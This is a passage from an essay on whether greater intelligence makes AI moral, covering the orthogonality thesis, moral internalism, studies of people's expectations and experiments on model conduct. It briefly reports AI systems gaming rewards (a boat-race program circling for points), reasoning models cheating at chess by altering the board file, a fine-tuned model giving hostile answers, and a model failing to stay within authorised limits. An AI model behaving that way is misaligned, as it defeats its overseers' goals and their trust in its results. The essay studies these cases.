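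Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who minds pain as most people do, except for pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. This man would agree to an operation without anaesthetic on Tuesday to avoid a mild headache on Monday. Parfit thought this was irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says such a man could still be brilliant at planning.

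Bostrom also allows some exceptions. A very simple machine might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong concedes that, because of such cases, the thesis "taken literally, is false". He defends a narrower version, in which highly intelligent agents can have almost any final goal that is not too complex and does not refer to their own intelligence.

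Armstrong argues that anyone who denies even this version must accept some very strong claims. There would have to be a goal that no efficient machine could ever have, even if a whole society spent a million years trying to build one. A society that badly wanted to achieve the goal itself would also have to fail. But if a tyrant threatened to destroy a country unless it made as many paperclips as it could, its engineers would surely become very good at making them. A critic could reply that the engineers only want to stay alive, so paperclips are not their final goal. The example shows that intelligence can serve almost any goal, which is slightly different from showing that an intelligent mind could have almost any final goal.

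The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which are likely. Someone who accepts it could still expect superintelligent machines to be good, because the people who build them will want them to be, or expect a disaster, because it may be very hard to give a machine the goals its builders intend. Armstrong says the thesis is mainly useful in practice for warning designers that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

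### Could a machine reason its way to morality?

The best case against the thesis compares morality to mathematics. Nobody can see or touch a prime number, but people worked out by reasoning that there are infinitely many of them. If there are moral truths, reasoning may be the way to discover them too. It would be strange if a machine could prove theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove and yet not work out that torture is wrong. We can imagine someone who reasons superbly about everything except evolution, which he rejects, but we would not expect better general reasoning to leave that one error in place. So our ability to imagine a brilliant paperclip maker is little evidence of what a superintelligence would be like.

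*Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung 2024) describes two other arguments of this kind. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon point out that people can ask whether their goals are sensible, and argue that a superintelligence should be able to do the same and notice that endless paperclips are not worth having. Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as support. If he is right, a machine that learned to reason well would probably also learn moral sensitivity, and removing that sensitivity might damage its other abilities.

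Even if the machine knew what was right, it might not do it. Olle Häggström, a mathematician, has described an argument that tries to close this gap with moral internalism. It runs:

1. Some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks (moral realism).
2. It is possible to know these truths.
3. A superintelligence would therefore know them.
4. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism).
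5. So a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of the philosophers who specialise in such questions accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% did so for internalism, while 45% favoured the opposite of internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% of these philosophers (0.65 × 0.41) would hold both. Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the real figure is probably lower.

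Many internalists also hold a weaker view than the argument needs. They say only that a moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. A machine with a weak motive to spare people would still make paperclips if its motive to make them was much stronger.

### Why a machine might keep a bad goal

Dung replies to Railton, Müller and Cannon that the orthogonality thesis is about how intelligence relates to goals, not to moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any philosopher and still have no motive to act on their conclusions. It might also be able to reconsider its final goal but have no reason to change it.

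Suppose someone offers a father a pill that would make him stop loving his daughter and care only about collecting stamps. The pill comes with a magnificent stamp collection, so he would be very happy after taking it. He refuses because he judges the offer by what he cares about now. Similarly, suppose a machine's only goal is to make paperclips. It could make a billion if it kept that goal, but only a few thousand if it adopted the goal of relieving suffering. It will keep its goal, even if it correctly concludes that relieving suffering would be morally better.

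Changing a final goal is usually bad by the standard of that goal, but not always. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that others will not trade with unless they can check that it keeps its promises. If a supplier offered the paperclip machine steel on that condition, the machine could make more paperclips by coming to value keeping its word for its own sake. An agent might also start with a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. But then someone has already given it a good goal, and intelligence only helps it achieve that goal.

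People often reflect on their deepest goals and change them, which seems to count against Dung's argument. He suggests that humans' real final goals may be biological drives, such as those for air and food, which nobody revises. This is not very convincing, because hunger strikers refuse food for a cause, sometimes until they die. And if only goals that people never give up count as final, it is true by definition that nobody revises them. His stronger reply is that machines may differ from people, because something other than their reasoning may fix their goals.

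The argument works best for a machine with one definite goal. Bostrom says people may let their values drift because they do not know exactly what they value. If training left a machine with many vague and conflicting tendencies, it might be in the same position. Thinking harder could then change what it pursued, but not necessarily for the better.

Dung answers Häggström's argument by looking more closely at what internalism means. A strong internalist can accept that a machine might say killing is wrong and then, without hesitating, turn everyone into paperclips. He can say that the machine never made a genuine moral judgement, just as he says about the amoral landlord, but Dung adds that this "is not comforting."

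A realist can reply that this machine would then be missing something most people know, although it is supposed to be better than them at finding the truth. The essay *the domain of orthogonality* argues that if moral truths motivate anyone who knows them, a large part of Bostrom's graph represents agents that could not exist. Bostrom answers that a machine could be perfect at finding means to ends and still lack a faculty needed to grasp moral truths fully.

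Whether a far more intelligent machine would be morally better depends largely on what moral knowledge is like. A physicist who has been colour-blind from birth may know everything about wavelengths without knowing what red looks like, and becoming a better physicist will not help. Grasping that suffering matters may be like seeing red, in which case more intelligence might never produce it, or it may be more like arithmetic, which a superintelligence should manage easily. Philosophers have not settled which comparison is better, and many deny that there are moral truths to grasp.

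Dung also argues from how engineers build AI systems. Most leading systems go through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to maximize a reward that its designers define. Designers can reward almost anything, and the program will become skilled at getting it. In 2016 the AI company OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of for finishing the race. The program became skilled at scoring points by driving in circles and hitting the same targets repeatedly, though this was not the goal its designers had in mind.

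The boat race requires far less than superintelligence, and Dung leaves open whether a machine could learn to solve a wide range of real problems whatever reward it is trained on. If only some rewards produce such general ability, intelligence would rule out some goals. He also says it is less clear how the argument applies to systems that learn in ways other than reinforcement learning. This matters because language models, the programs behind chatbots, first learn to predict text that people wrote and then go through reinforcement learning.

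### What people expect of an intelligent machine

Most people seem to expect intelligent machines to be good, despite Dung's distinction between knowing what is right and wanting to do it. For *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett ran nine experiments with 3,895 people, most of them British, and published their plans for each in advance. In one, 362 people read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, whose intelligence was very low. They then read that a pill had made Tom superhumanly intelligent, or that a technical breakthrough had done the same for OmegaAI. The researchers told them that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve goals, whatever the goals were.

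Ratings of how well Tom or OmegaAI understood morality rose by about 2.4 points on a scale from 1 to 7. That is reasonable, since a more capable mind should be better at predicting what people will condemn. But people also expected both to care more about fairness, helping others and avoiding harm, with ratings rising by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.8 for OmegaAI. Trust in OmegaAI rose by about 2 points, while trust in Tom barely changed.

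In the last experiment, the researchers asked 365 people directly how much the gain in intelligence would change each trait. Participants again said it would increase moral motivation by similar amounts in the man and the machine. They also thought both would become more dangerous, so they were not simply assuming that a cleverer mind is better in every way. Across the nine experiments, however, the gain in intelligence had no consistent effect on how dangerous the AI seemed.

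Oddly, people expected a bigger moral improvement in the machine than in Tom. More intelligent humans behave slightly better on average, which is some reason to expect more of Tom. Myers and Everett suggest that people credit a man with ordinary moral feelings however unintelligent he is, but think a machine has to work morality out. People may also have assumed that OmegaAI's developers would make sure it behaved well.

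People rated an imaginary machine after a short description, so the ratings might not predict how much people would rely on a real one. Nor are the ratings evidence of how a real one would behave. Myers and Everett add that the expectation may be roughly right about today's systems, but for the wrong reason. More capable language models tend to agree more closely with human moral opinion, but the researchers attribute this largely to companies' efforts to train them to do so. If companies did less of this training, people who trusted the models for their intelligence would have no warning that this agreement might weaken.

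### Do more capable models behave better?

Some studies find that more capable models make moral judgements closer to people's. Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto, whom Myers and Everett cite, gave 52 language models dilemmas about a driverless car that must hit one group of people or another. Among models with public designs, larger ones tended to give answers closer to those of most humans, but newer versions of a model were not consistently closer than older ones. Agreement with most people also doesn't make an answer right, and hypothetical dilemmas test a model's judgement more than its conduct.

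AI companies sometimes report better conduct as well. In November 2025 Anthropic said that its new model Claude Opus 4.5, one of the most capable available, was also the best aligned it had released, meaning the one that most reliably behaved as Anthropic intended. Anthropic was assessing its own product, which it had trained to behave well.

Other results point the opposite way. Shirado (2025) and a colleague had language models play a game in groups of four. Each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them all or puts them all into a pool, which is doubled and shared equally. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with 200 points. But a player who contributes gets back only 50 of her own 100, so each player earns more by keeping her points and still taking her share of the pool.

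OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, while its o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, contributed 20% of the time. The two models differ in more than reasoning, so the researchers also told GPT-4o to reason step by step before deciding. This cut its contributions nearly in half, and telling it to reflect on its decision cut them by 58%.

Unlike a person, a model has nothing to spend its points on, so GPT-4o's generosity and o1's stinginess do not show that one was kind and the other selfish. But companies increasingly use such models to act on people's behalf, and a model whose calculations lead it not to cooperate could do harm whether or not it is selfish.

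Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, found something similar in 2025 when it told models to beat a very strong chess program. Reasoning models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek sometimes cheated by altering the file that recorded the position of the pieces. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried this only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. The less capable models may just not have thought of cheating, which would not make them more honest.

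Training can also change a model's conduct without making it more intelligent. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and some answers said that AI should enslave humans. Training on so few examples is unlikely to have changed its general ability much. Models of roughly similar ability from different companies also behave differently. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas in 2025, Google's models tended to exploit cooperative opponents, while Anthropic's Claude was unusually quick to forgive.

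In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is a single case, so it does not establish a trend.

None of these comparisons isolates intelligence. Companies usually change a model's size, training data and safety training together, so a newer model may behave better or worse for reasons unrelated to how well it reasons. A cleaner test would take one model, give half the copies extra training in mathematics and science but no moral training, and compare how all the copies behaved. Even then, the copies would have learned from billions of pages of human writing, much of it about right and wrong, and a mind that began with no human influence would lack that learning.

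### Teaching a machine to let go

If intelligence does not bring good conduct by itself, designers could try to teach machines what contemplatives try to teach people. Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) propose four principles, drawn mainly from Buddhism, in *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*, originally titled *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*. Mindfulness means monitoring one's own reasoning, so that a machine might notice when a minor aim has taken over. Emptiness means treating every belief and goal as an approximation that depends on its context. Non-duality means giving up a strict boundary between oneself and others. Boundless care means wanting all beings to flourish, without favouring any.

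To test these ideas, the researchers gave GPT-4o 100 requests from AILuminate, a collection of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers on subjects such as self-harm and hate speech. They added instructions to the requests, some conveying one principle and another combining them all. A second language model scored the safety of each reply. Most of the instructions improved the scores significantly over those for the unchanged requests. The later version of the paper reports an improvement of 0.96 standard deviations. If the scores followed bell curves, a random reply with the instructions would score higher than a random reply without them about 75% of the time.

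The paper also reports that the instructions increased models' cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by more than seven standard deviations. Psychologists usually call 0.8 standard deviations a large effect, but the figure here is so high mostly because a model's behaviour varies little between runs. If a model cooperates in 40% of rounds without the instructions and 75% with them, and the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, the increase is seven standard deviations, although the model still defects in a quarter of rounds. When a software developer repeated the test on three models, the instructions had less effect on the more capable ones, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

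The AILuminate result does not show that Buddhist ideas in particular made the replies safer. The baseline had no added instruction, and telling GPT-4o to think carefully about possible harm might have worked as well. The scoring model may also have given higher scores to replies that sounded compassionate.

A model also does not become free of attachment by following an instruction to hold its goals lightly. To show that a mind is free of attachment, we would need some sign that it had something to cling to and let it go. GPT-4o was following its instructions, and it might have played ruthlessly if instructed to. Aristotle's drunk man can similarly recite the verses of Empedocles without understanding them. In the ReSource Project, by contrast, nobody told participants to be generous when they decided how much to give.

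Laukkonen and colleagues describe these tests as a pilot and want to build the principles into machines. Their proposals include adding clauses to the written rules that some companies use in training, such as one stating that no goal has absolute status, and rewarding a model during training when it identifies and revises a rigid assumption. They do not rely on greater intelligence to make machines wise, and they fear a period in which machines surpass people at many tasks but lack the wisdom to use their abilities well.

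The researchers say, however, that a machine which fully understood its connection with other conscious beings might come to care about them naturally. The Tibetan monastics give some reason to doubt this, since they firmly denied the self but were less willing than anyone else to give their medicine to a stranger. Emptiness could also undermine care. A machine that treats all its goals as provisional might treat kindness as provisional too, and give it up when someone offers a clever argument, as Yasutani gave up the ordinary meaning of his vow not to kill. The researchers want machines to learn all four principles together, but they have not shown that care would survive such an argument.

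Researchers could test whether training changes a model more than instructions do. They could train one copy of a model on the principles and leave another as it was, then give both a long task with no mention of Buddhism. When each copy had nearly finished, they would tell it to stop and hand the work to a rival. If the trained copy stopped more readily, even when it could have carried on unnoticed, it would have learned something that doesn't depend on the prompt. Laukkonen and colleagues would be satisfied with that result, because they think a machine could act as an enlightened person would without experiencing anything. A Buddhist might say that a machine with no experience had never been attached to the task.
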